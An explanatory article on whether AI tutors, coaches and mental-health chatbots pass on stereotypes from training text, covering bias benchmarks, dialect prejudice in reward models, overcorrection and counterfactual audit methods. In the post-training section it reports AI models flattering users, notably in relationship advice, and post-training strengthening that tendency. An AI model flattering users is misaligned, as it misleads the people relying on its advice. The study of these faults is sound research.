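# Whether AI tutors, coaches and mental-health chatbots reproduce biases from their training data

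## The claim, the systems and the terms

AI tutors, career coaches and mental-health chatbots are programs that converse with students, workers or people in distress and offer explanations, advice or comfort. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text. These models learn from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, which includes stereotypes, low expectations of certain pupils and fear of the mentally ill. Many researchers and critics hold that the models reproduce these attitudes. They say that tutors treat some children as less capable, that coaches steer women towards flexible hours and men towards money, and that chatbots respond less warmly to some people in distress than to others.

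Stated like that, the claim combines assertions about text, training, products and people's lives. People can easily take evidence for one as evidence for all of them, so it helps to know what the systems are and how companies build them before considering each assertion separately.

### Who uses these systems, and for what

A tutoring system explains lessons, sets exercises, marks work and comments on drafts. Khanmigo, a well-known example from the online education platform Khan Academy, is a one-to-one tutor meant to help pupils without giving them the answer. Its pilot had reached more than 65,000 students by the time Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) published the interview *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024). Many pupils use a general chatbot instead. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026)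 surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these, 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way.

Coaching here means advice about work, such as which job to go for, how to prepare for an interview and what to ask for in a negotiation. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) describes the attraction of AI coaching as cheap personal guidance on a scale that human coaches could not match. Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, in which 27% had turned to AI for career advice and 14% said the advice significantly influenced their decisions. The organisation over-sampled women, people of colour, people without a four-year degree and people with criminal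 records, so the figures are only a rough guide to the country as a whole. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations with its model Claude. Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of them, and 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers.

Use for mental-health support is the hardest of the three to measure. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many had received counselling from a professional. Nearly two-thirds of these chatbot users had told nobody, so there is usually no parent or clinician who could notice if the advice is biased. Other surveys found lower rates. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 12% of teenagers had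 sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and the figure for American adults in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) is 10%. The surveys differ in age group and wording. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) notes that most surveys of "mental health use" combine crisis help, companionship, general information and the search for a service, which are very different uses.

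### From a general model to a tutor or a coach

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. After trillions of words, the model's predictions reflect whatever regularities in the text made the next word easier to guess, including harmful as well as useful ones. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves with users by training it on example answers, on human judgements of which of two answers is better, or on rewards from an automatic grader.

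In its own data on advice conversations, Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with or flatter the user in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. To train against this, the company invented relationship scenarios that imitated the ways users push back, had the model write two answers to each, and had a second copy of the model grade the answers against a written statement of how Claude should behave. The next version, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered users half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and less often on other subjects too. Anthropic cautions that it cannot attribute the improvement to this training in particular, because so much changes between versions.

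The example at least suggests that post-training can change how a model advises people. But somebody had already measured the fault in that case, and post-training may well leave unmeasured biases in advice unchanged. It can also introduce bias, because the people and programs that grade answers have biases of their own, and their grades are training data too.

A company that sells an AI tutor rarely trains a model from scratch. Instead, it rents a general-purpose model and adds text before each student's message. This text includes a block of instructions called the system prompt ("You are a patient maths tutor; never give the final answer") and often some information about the student, such as a first name, a grade level, past marks or a summary of earlier sessions. The model receives all of this as a single text and predicts a reply. Anything in that text can affect the reply, including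 details that the company put there for another purpose.

Schools hold much of this detail. The Hechinger Report, an American news organisation that covers education, reports that learning platforms already collect prior achievement and language status, and that a model can sometimes infer a student's identity from the writing alone. A worker or patient who types a life story into a general chatbot volunteers similar details. Many tests leave out what a product adds to a model, such as a system prompt. Flathers and colleagues, for instance, sent their questions to 41 models with no system prompt, so a product built on one of those models could behave better or worse.

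### What counts as bias

Suppose two pupils write to the same AI tutor. One types, "I'm Emily, I'm in eighth grade and I got 6 out of 10 on my fractions quiz. What should I practise next?" The other sends the same message, except that it begins "I'm Carlos".

The name is a demographic cue, which is any information that suggests to a model who the user may be. A cue is explicit if the user or the product states the fact ("the student is Hispanic") and implicit if a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation implies it. An implicit cue can suggest several traits at once. "Carlos" may suggest a boy, an ethnic background and perhaps immigrant parents. Born and colleagues, who used first names and pronouns to signal gender in one experiment, warn that names can also signal race, age or social class.

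Suppose the tutor sends Emily on to word problems and Carlos back to adding halves and quarters. If it does this regularly with names like these, there is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in what a system gives two groups, whether or not the difference is justified. One pair of replies would not establish a disparity, because an LLM's word choice is partly random and it may answer Emily differently the next time. Researchers therefore send each version many times.

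Stereotypes are a likely form of training-data bias. A stereotype is a general belief about a group that people apply to its members regardless of what each is like. Stanford HAI gives examples from stories that language models wrote about classrooms. A character called Maria was almost never the star student, while one called Priya often was. The stereotype about Priya is flattering, but it is based on as little knowledge of the pupil as the one about Maria. Training material has a training-data bias when it systematically links a group with traits, abilities or needs in a way that misjudges the group's members.

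A disparity is not necessarily a bias. Flathers and colleagues gave models the same clinical facts, worded once as a clinician would put them and once as a patient would. Many models answered the clinician as a consulting colleague would and gave the patient simpler, more hedged advice. People may disagree about how much hedging a patient needs, but few would want the two answers to be identical.

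*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a definition that is still useful: a computer technology is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Discrimination must be both systematic and unfair to count as bias. A single insulting reply to Carlos is unfair, but it isn't systematic if no other Carlos ever receives one like it. If a tutor reliably uses slightly longer sentences with Carlos but teaches him just as well, the difference is systematic but not unfair. The definition leaves open which grounds are inappropriate, and much of the disagreement about AI advice is over that question.

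### Where a bias can come from

The same workshop report summarises three kinds of bias, classified by origin, that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the technology. It can be unintentional. Friedman and colleagues cite work from 1987 on designers of educational software, who sometimes made programs that suited males better than females without realising it. Technical bias comes from design decisions, such as reducing something qualitative to a number. Emergent bias appears only once real people use the technology. The report gives the example of American learning software, much of which taught through games that rewarded competitive, individual play, which could disadvantage pupils from cultures that prize cooperation.

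The claim is that AI tutors, coaches and chatbots reproduce preexisting bias, meaning prejudice that was already in society, entered the text they were trained on and then appeared in their advice. The bias still originates in society, but its usual route into systems has changed since 1996, because no designer needs to share the prejudice or even to have come across it.

Technical and emergent bias can produce disparities that look much the same from outside. A developer trying to keep a model from belittling minority students might reward encouraging answers so heavily that the model stops telling those students what is wrong with their essays. This would be overcorrection, a bias in the opposite direction to the stereotype, which researchers attribute to training meant to remove the stereotype. It would fit most naturally under technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme. Emergent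 bias may appear when a tutor written for schools in Ohio misjudges pupils in Nairobi, for reasons nobody could have found in the design while it was used only in Ohio.

A gap in the output does not show what caused it. Born and colleagues, who analysed 86,000 queries, acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether the difference in advice came from the pretraining data, later training on human feedback, system prompts or the way models sample words. To find out, researchers would have to alter the training data, compare saved copies of a model from different points in its training, or examine its internal workings.

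### The claim in seven steps

With Carlos as the example, the full claim runs as follows.

1. The text contains the bias. Writing about school links names like his with struggling pupils, more than the facts about such pupils warrant.
2. The model learns it. After pretraining, the name makes words about difficulty and remedial work more probable.
3. The bias survives post-training. The developer's later training on good answers leaves the association in place, or hides it only in the situations that the developer tested.
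4. The product reveals who the user is. The name, or something else that works as a cue, reaches the model along with the question about fractions.
5. The answer changes. Carlos gets easier exercises than Emily, and he gets them regularly.
6. The change is unjustified. Nothing about his quiz, his marks or his wishes called for it.
7. It does harm. He spends the term on work he could already do and learns less than he would have with Emily's exercises.

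The whole claim requires all seven steps, and no one can be more sure of it than of its weakest step. But a failure at one step does not refute the others. If a tutoring company strips out names and every other cue, the fourth step fails and Carlos gets the same help as Emily. The association is still in the model, and another company that uses the model may pass the names along. Similarly, Born and colleagues studied the advice that models give but not what users do with it, so they leave the seventh step, harm, as an open question. Their finding that the advice differs does not depend on that step.

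Later steps can also be true when earlier ones are false. If Carlos gets easier work because of a badly written system prompt, training data isn't the cause, but he still loses out. The first three steps concern causes and matter most to an engineer deciding what to fix, while a parent would reasonably start with the last step.

Some cases fit the list awkwardly. A person who asks a chatbot for help with schizophrenia has already stated the relevant fact, so the product has nothing to reveal. The worry there is stigma, meaning negative beliefs about people with a condition, such as that they are dangerous or that others should avoid them. A system can also serve some users badly while answering everyone alike, as the competitive learning games did. Stanford researchers asked models to comment on school essays without describing the writer. Mei Tan, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report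 that the feedback was rather discouraging and heavily focused on corrections. Some pupils may thrive on such feedback and others may give up, but comparing Emily's answer with Carlos's would not show this difference.

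## How bias in training text becomes bias in a model

If an AI tutor gives a student named Carlos easier exercises because of his name, the obvious place to look for the cause is the model's training text. Most companies keep that text secret, but a few research groups publish theirs, along with copies of the model saved at many points in training. Outsiders can then compare what the text contains with what the model learns from it.

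### From word counts to preferences

At each step of pretraining, the program gives the model a penalty equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The penalty is small if p is near 1 and large if p is near 0. Suppose that in the training text "she" follows "the nurse said that" 80% of the time and "he" follows it 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" the probability p and "he" the remainder, its average penalty is

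−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

Suppose one of two possible words follows a phrase 80% of the time in the training text, and the model gives that word probability p and the other word 1 − p. The model's average loss, the error that training reduces, is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 if the model treats the two words as equally likely. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text, including any that reflect a stereotype.

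Long passages rarely recur word for word, so the model can't store how often each word follows each passage. Instead, training adjusts internal numbers that the model uses for all its predictions, so a sentence about one Maria who failed a test slightly changes what it predicts about other Marias. Words can therefore produce a general tendency in the model merely by often appearing near each other.

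Researchers often measure how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

P(u) is the share of passages that contain the word u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both u and v. A score of zero means that the words are unrelated, and each additional point doubles how often they occur together.

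In an invented collection of a million passages about school, "Carlos" appears in 2,000 and "Emily" in 3,000, while "struggling" appears in 50,000 and "gifted" in 20,000. Since 5% of all passages contain "struggling", we would expect 100 of the passages that mention Carlos to contain it by chance, but in this example 200 do.

| Pair of words | Passages expected by chance | Passages found | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
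| Carlos, struggling | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| Carlos, gifted | 40 | 20 | −1 |
| Emily, struggling | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Emily, gifted | 60 | 60 | 0 |

"Struggling" is a more common word than "gifted", so it appears more often even in the passages about Emily, by 2.5 to 1. In the passages about Carlos, the ratio is 10 to 1. The two-point gap between Carlos's PMI scores reflects this fourfold difference. A model that had learned these proportions would tend to produce words about difficulty whenever his name came up.

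PMI ignores meaning, so a passage saying that Carlos was never struggling counts the same as one saying that he was. It also cannot show that an association is unwarranted. Some of the imbalance in real text may come from teachers whose low expectations of certain pupils affect how they write about them, and some may reflect real differences in how children are doing. Telling these apart requires comparing the text with separate evidence of how the children are doing.

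Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made that comparison for gender and jobs. They used OLMo, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and their share was highest for "homemaker", at 84.8%. The female share of these words was also lower than women's actual share of those jobs in American labour statistics.

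The researchers then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted the gendered words it produced. After pretraining alone, the gender balance of the model's output closely followed that of the text across occupations, though it under-represented women slightly more than the text did. So for jobs and gender, there is good evidence that the text contains the bias and that the model learns it.

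### How early the bias appears

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the process over time and for more kinds of stereotype. They tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), mostly from OLMo 2, a successor to OLMo, and Pythia, another open family of models.

Their main test used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence was more probable, so a model with no overall tendency either way scores 50%. The table shows the scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion internal numbers, on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 pairs.

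| Point in training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of the way through pretraining | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of the way through pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Nearly all of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of pretraining, and almost two-thirds of it came in the first 0.5%. The model's general skill at predicting words improved quickly over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the two have the same cause, since a stereotype is a frequent pattern of words and a model picks up such patterns as it learns which words go together.

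They checked this against the training text. In one sentence pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and the other as full of "diligent" people. The researchers counted how often "Italy" occurred within 40 words of each adjective in a sample of the text, calculated a PMI for each, and took the difference. After doing this for every pair, they tested whether the model's preferences were strongest for the pairs with the largest differences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no such relationship. It was present in both OLMo 2 and Pythia from step 2,000 of training onwards, and it lasted through post-training in OLMo 2, the only one they followed that far.

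This is still a correlation, and words that often occur together may differ from other words in ways the researchers didn't allow for. Changing the text is a better test, so Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same design, which other researchers had trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The models' scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet, a second collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The choice of text seems to matter, but no mixture removed the preference on both tests.

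The effects of removing text were also hard to predict. Removing posts from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by an automatic quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

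Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ten Pythia models trained on the same text, but with different random starting numbers and document orders, scored between 48.8% and 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores spanned 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so this is a difference of 14 pairs. The researchers tested only one model for each mixture of text, so a gap of two or three points between mixtures could easily come from the random start.

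Features of the sentences other than stereotypes, perhaps the length or spelling of particular words, also affect scores on the sentence test. Before any training, the OLMo 2 model consisted of random numbers and had no associations with any religion, yet it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the pairs about religion. The rise in this figure during training is therefore more informative than its level at any one point.

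None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. A preference between two sentences about Italians is also very different from advice to a pupil. Yahia and colleagues did test the models with multiple-choice questions, but the smaller ones tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question, which could make them look unbiased. The study gives a convincing account of when small models acquire stereotypes, but it doesn't show how much those stereotypes affect a commercial tutor's behaviour.

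### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training might change a model internally even if its score stays the same, because two different mechanisms can produce the same score. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change using activation patching, which involves running the same sentence through a model three times.

1. In the clean run, they record the model's internal state at every word and every layer. (A layer is one of the successive stages of calculation through which the model passes a text.)
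2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", so that the model has less information about whom the sentence describes. The preference for the stereotype shrinks.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but put back one internal state from the clean run. If much of the preference returns, that state helps to cause it.

The result is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

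(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender stereotypes, the pretrained OLMo 2 model's preference without noise was 0.241, measured as an average difference in log probability. Adding noise reduced it to 0.145, and restoring the group word's state at the first layer reversed 70% of that drop.

The researchers then put states from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, and vice versa. The transplanted states worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training had not changed how the model represents the stereotype. At the first layer, the recovered share differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across three families of small models and three kinds of stereotype.

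The strength of the preference changed a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, but fell by 9% in Meta's Llama 3.2. For race, it fell by 2% to 4% in all three models. All of the falls were within the margin of error.

A simple explanation for the successful transplants is that post-training had hardly altered these models. The similarity between their internal numbers before and after was above 0.98, where 1 means identical. The post-training these small models received left the stereotypes intact. A company that post-trains its model much more heavily, or aims the training at stereotypes, might get a different result.

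### Prejudice about dialect

Dialect can act as an implicit cue to race. Around 1960, psychologists developed the matched-guise technique to study how people judge such cues. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or accents and rate the speakers. Since the message is the same, any difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the groups associated with each language or accent.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect Prejudice Predicts AI Decisions about People's Character, Employability, and Criminality*, adapted this method for language models and called it matched-guise probing. They gave models texts, such as tweets, in African American English or Standard American English and had them predict the writer's traits. In one version, the Standard American English texts were translations of the African American English ones, so only the dialect differed. In another,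 the texts were unrelated, which allows for the possibility that people talk about different things in different dialects.

To calculate the score, the researcher puts a text into a frame such as "He says '...'. He is" and records the probability the model assigns to a trait as the next word. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after a text in African American English and 0.001 after its translation into the standard dialect, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.69. The trait's association score is the average of these logarithms over many pairs of texts. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English than with the standard dialect.

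Researchers call a bias overt if it appears when the text names a group, and covert if it appears only in response to a cue such as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert biases in models trained on human preferences, which is surprising because this training is meant to make models less harmful. But they tested finished models that also differ in many other ways, so the preference training may not be the cause.

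To isolate the effect, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the preference training themselves in *Aligning to What?*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 using three methods and several sets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and measured the association scores before and after.

Llama 3 initially linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. All three methods left the overall pattern in place, although overt bias changed more readily. When the texts in the two dialects were unrelated, almost every model also linked less prestigious jobs with African American English.

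The researchers also translated about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English, in case the models needed more exposure to it. This changed the scores but not the overall pattern. Meta's own post-trained version, Llama 3 Instruct, had far more training than the researchers could provide. Its pattern was perhaps the flattest of all, but it had a different skew, linking nearly every trait, good or bad, with the standard dialect.

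This supports the view that ordinary preference training does little about covert bias, but the experiment wasn't a very demanding test of that training. Barnhart and colleagues used a low-compute method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Their examples rewarded harmless answers in general, and there was no particular reason to expect a model to learn anything about dialect from them. Tweets are also unlike the messages people send to a tutor.

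Preference training may also add new bias. Developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and tested the models again.

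The reward models picked the better answer less often when the text was translated into African American English. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asks for help interpreting a blood test. In standard English, the reward model gave a higher score to a cautious answer that recommended a health professional. In African American English, it favoured an answer that cheerfully offered to review the results. Chatbots trained on such scores could learn to be less careful with some users, although Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot to test this.

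All 17 reward models also scored standard English above the translated text, even when the user's prompt was in African American English. This finding is less secure, because when the researchers used texts that people had written, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured the standard version and nine favoured the African American English one. The machine translations may have sounded unnatural, in which case low scores would not be evidence of prejudice. Users also may not want a chatbot to copy their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used the standard dialect. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, since nobody benefits when a model chooses a worse answer.

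### Overcorrection

Some models rate women and minorities higher, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply reproduced old prejudices. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and similar details to suggest a man or woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

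The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to the three minority groups than to White applicants. In further tests on GPT-3.5, one of the models, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, describes a version of this research with 11 models, in which the differences were often just a few percentage points. The article suggests the differences may be a sign of overcorrection in post-training. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because they didn't compare any model before and after post-training.

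Many people think of schoolteaching as women's work, so the higher ratings for women could instead come from a stereotype in the pretraining text. The higher ratings for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants are harder to explain that way. Gaebler and colleagues point out that some other hiring studies found disparities in the opposite direction, so the pattern is not universal across language models.

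Thaler and colleagues found better evidence for overcorrection by comparing the same model at different stages of training. After pretraining, OLMo under-represented women in most occupations. A version trained further on example answers was more balanced. A third version, also trained on preferences, over-represented women in most occupations. In healthcare support jobs, for instance, the pretrained model's output was split almost evenly between men and women, while the final model's output was further from an even split than in any other sector.

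The preference data may have caused this without anyone intending it. Each example pairs an answer the model should imitate with one it should avoid. Male words outnumbered female ones in both, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the answers to imitate and 20.4% in the answers to avoid. Training on the contrast could push the model away from male words, and nothing in the method would stop it at an even balance. Thaler and colleagues consider this explanation likely but did not retrain a model to test it. They also had to use different kinds of prompt for the pretrained and post-trained models, which may account for some of the change.

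Much of the conflict between this result and the finding that post-training changes little comes from what the researchers measured. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences, while Thaler and colleagues counted words in text that the model wrote itself. Post-training mostly teaches a model how to write replies, so it could change the replies a great deal while leaving the underlying associations much the same. The final OLMo model mentioned women more often for almost every occupation, but the shift was smaller for traditionally male jobs such as manual labour, leaving the old ranking of occupations partly visible.

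Post-training can also strengthen some biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how a hint in the prompt can sway a model's answer, as when the model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. In the one family of models studied, post-training made the internal pattern behind this tendency three to five times stronger. These biases are not social stereotypes, but the result is a counterexample to the general claim that post-training changes little.

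A single tutor could therefore give Carlos easier exercises because of an association from pretraining and praise his weak essay too warmly because of a habit from post-training. Auditors who found only the excessive praise might wrongly conclude that the stereotype was gone. Developers trying to reduce bias need to know which problem they are dealing with, because more training against the stereotype could make the excessive praise worse.

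### From a disparity back to the documents

No published study appears to have traced a disparity in the replies of an AI tutor or mental-health chatbot to particular documents in its training data. Doing so would be the most direct proof that the disparity came from the data.

The obvious way to test whether a document affects a model's answers is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answers change. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this usually takes far too much computing power, because every document requires a new training run. Researchers can instead use influence functions, which estimate mathematically how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. But the results may depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that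 one type of method may give an incomplete picture of which data mattered, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the conclusion they want.

Another approach is to train a model on a collection of text small enough for people to know well. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained one on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters. They used a second network to separate the model's internal activity into distinct features, and checked which features became active for 665 short prompts such as "His wife". The most stable features concerned gender and kinship, as a reader of the novels might expect. This result links what the model learned to the novels as a whole, but not to particular passages. The model could barely hold a conversation and was even less able to give advice.

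A realistic experiment on a tutor would fall between these. Researchers could take an open model, remove or rewrite a whole class of text in its training data, such as stories and reports about pupils from one group, and retrain the model several times from different random starts. They could then send each version the messages from Emily and Carlos. The models trained without Reddit come closest to this so far, but researchers measured their preferences between sentences and did not test them as tutors.

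## How unequal treatment is measured

Researchers usually use a counterfactual audit to test whether an AI tutor treats students differently based on demographic group. They send the model the same request many times and change only the demographic cue, for example by replacing the name Emily with Carlos. Economists developed the idea to study hiring. They sent employers identical CVs under different names, and White-sounding names received more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

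An audit of a fractions tutor would have five steps.

1. Fix the request. The researchers write, say, 200 messages from pupils, each with a quiz mark and a question.
2. Vary the cue. They make two copies of each message, one from Emily and one from Carlos.
3. Repeat. They send each copy several times.
4. Score. They turn each reply into a number, such as the difficulty of the exercises in it.
5. Compare in pairs. For each message, they subtract Carlos's score from Emily's and check whether the differences lean one way.

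Pairing removes variation unrelated to the names. A message about long division will get harder exercises than one about halves, whoever sends it. Researchers can lose this protection by accident, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They had five current models judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients under different names. In a side test, rewording the instructions seemed to shift ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that smaller sample happened to be on weaker applications. On shared applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

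### Choosing the cue

Most audits use one kind of cue and then draw conclusions about a whole group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the kind of cue matters. They used questions about healthcare, salaries and legal rights, such as what starting salary to ask for, and signalled in four ways that the user was Black or White:

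- a first name, in a note of the kind that chatbots store about users;
- dialect, by translating the question into African American English;
- dialogue history, meaning an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group;
- an explicit label, such as "User is a Black male".

They also tested gender, using every cue except dialect. In all, they sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2, and allowed only yes, no or a number as an answer.

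For each prompt, the researchers calculated how far the cue shifted the model's answer from its answer without a cue. If cues were interchangeable, two cues for the same group would shift the answers to the same prompts in the same way, so the correlation between their shifts would be close to 1.

| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
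| Dialogue histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Dialogue history and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

When race was signalled by the same kind of cue, the correlation between results for Black and White users was 0.98. So the answers depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled.

The choice of cue could even reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of topic and model, at least one cue showed a gap favouring Black users while another showed a gap favouring White users, and the margins of error did not overlap. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor using a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, since the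 names came from three lists that had almost identical effects and seem to have been counted as three separate cues.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often miss cues about the user's identity. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of the users explicitly labelled as Black. They identified 14.5% and 9.7%, respectively, from dialect, between about 5% and 36% from names, depending on the model and the list, and less than 2% from dialogue history. An audit that relies on names may therefore find little bias because the model often did not infer race from them.

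Another reason is that cues carry information besides the user's identity. An earlier conversation adds a lot of unrelated text, and a change of dialect changes the wording of the question. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than the other two models' answers did. A pupil could get worse help because of how she writes even if the model has not inferred her race, and a developer could not fix this by removing only names and labels.

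Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each. That seems right, and the cues should also match the product. A school tutor that receives a first name and a list of marks needs a different audit from a chatbot that stores months of conversation. Auditors also need several names per group, because with only one they cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name.

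### Noise between identical requests

Many audits report a flip rate, which is the share of cases where the answer changes when the cue changes. But a model's answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and comparing every pair of runs. The agent's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no set criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

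A flip rate of 10% could therefore be nothing but noise. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Suppose a tutor recommends remedial work to Emily with probability p and to Carlos with probability q. Two runs for Emily will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs for Carlos with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that Emily's answer differs from Carlos's is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

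The flip rate is the average noise plus the square of the real difference between p and q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, Carlos is ten percentage points more likely to get remedial work, but this bias raises the flip rate only from the 49% that noise alone would produce to 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. Over 1,000 messages, the two answers would differ about 500 times, with only Carlos getting remedial work in about 300 cases and only Emily in about 200. Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. A test of direction can still miss a bias that works against Carlos on some questions and against Emily on others, because the two effects cancel out.

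Researchers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran locally made the same decisions every time, but a model they used through an online service still varied. The audit should also use the settings that real users will have, even if those are noisier.

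### Scoring the replies

The easiest scores to compute come from counting features of the text. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) had models explain topics to students from different groups, then applied three readability formulas, which use features such as sentence and word length to estimate a US school grade. A formula always gives the same text the same score, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct, and a lower grade could mean the explanation is either patronising or better written.

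People can judge chatbots' replies, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, and check a sample of its scores against human ones. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) used this method to assess tutoring conversations on five questions, such as whether the tutor gave away the solution or left the pupil with something to do. Three education researchers labelled 180 of the tutors' replies after four workshops to refine the definitions. Agreement between the judge and the researchers ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the five questions, about as high as agreement among the researchers. The judge's mistakes could still follow a pattern. In one conversation, it twice gave the tutor credit for asking a question that the tutor had immediately answered.

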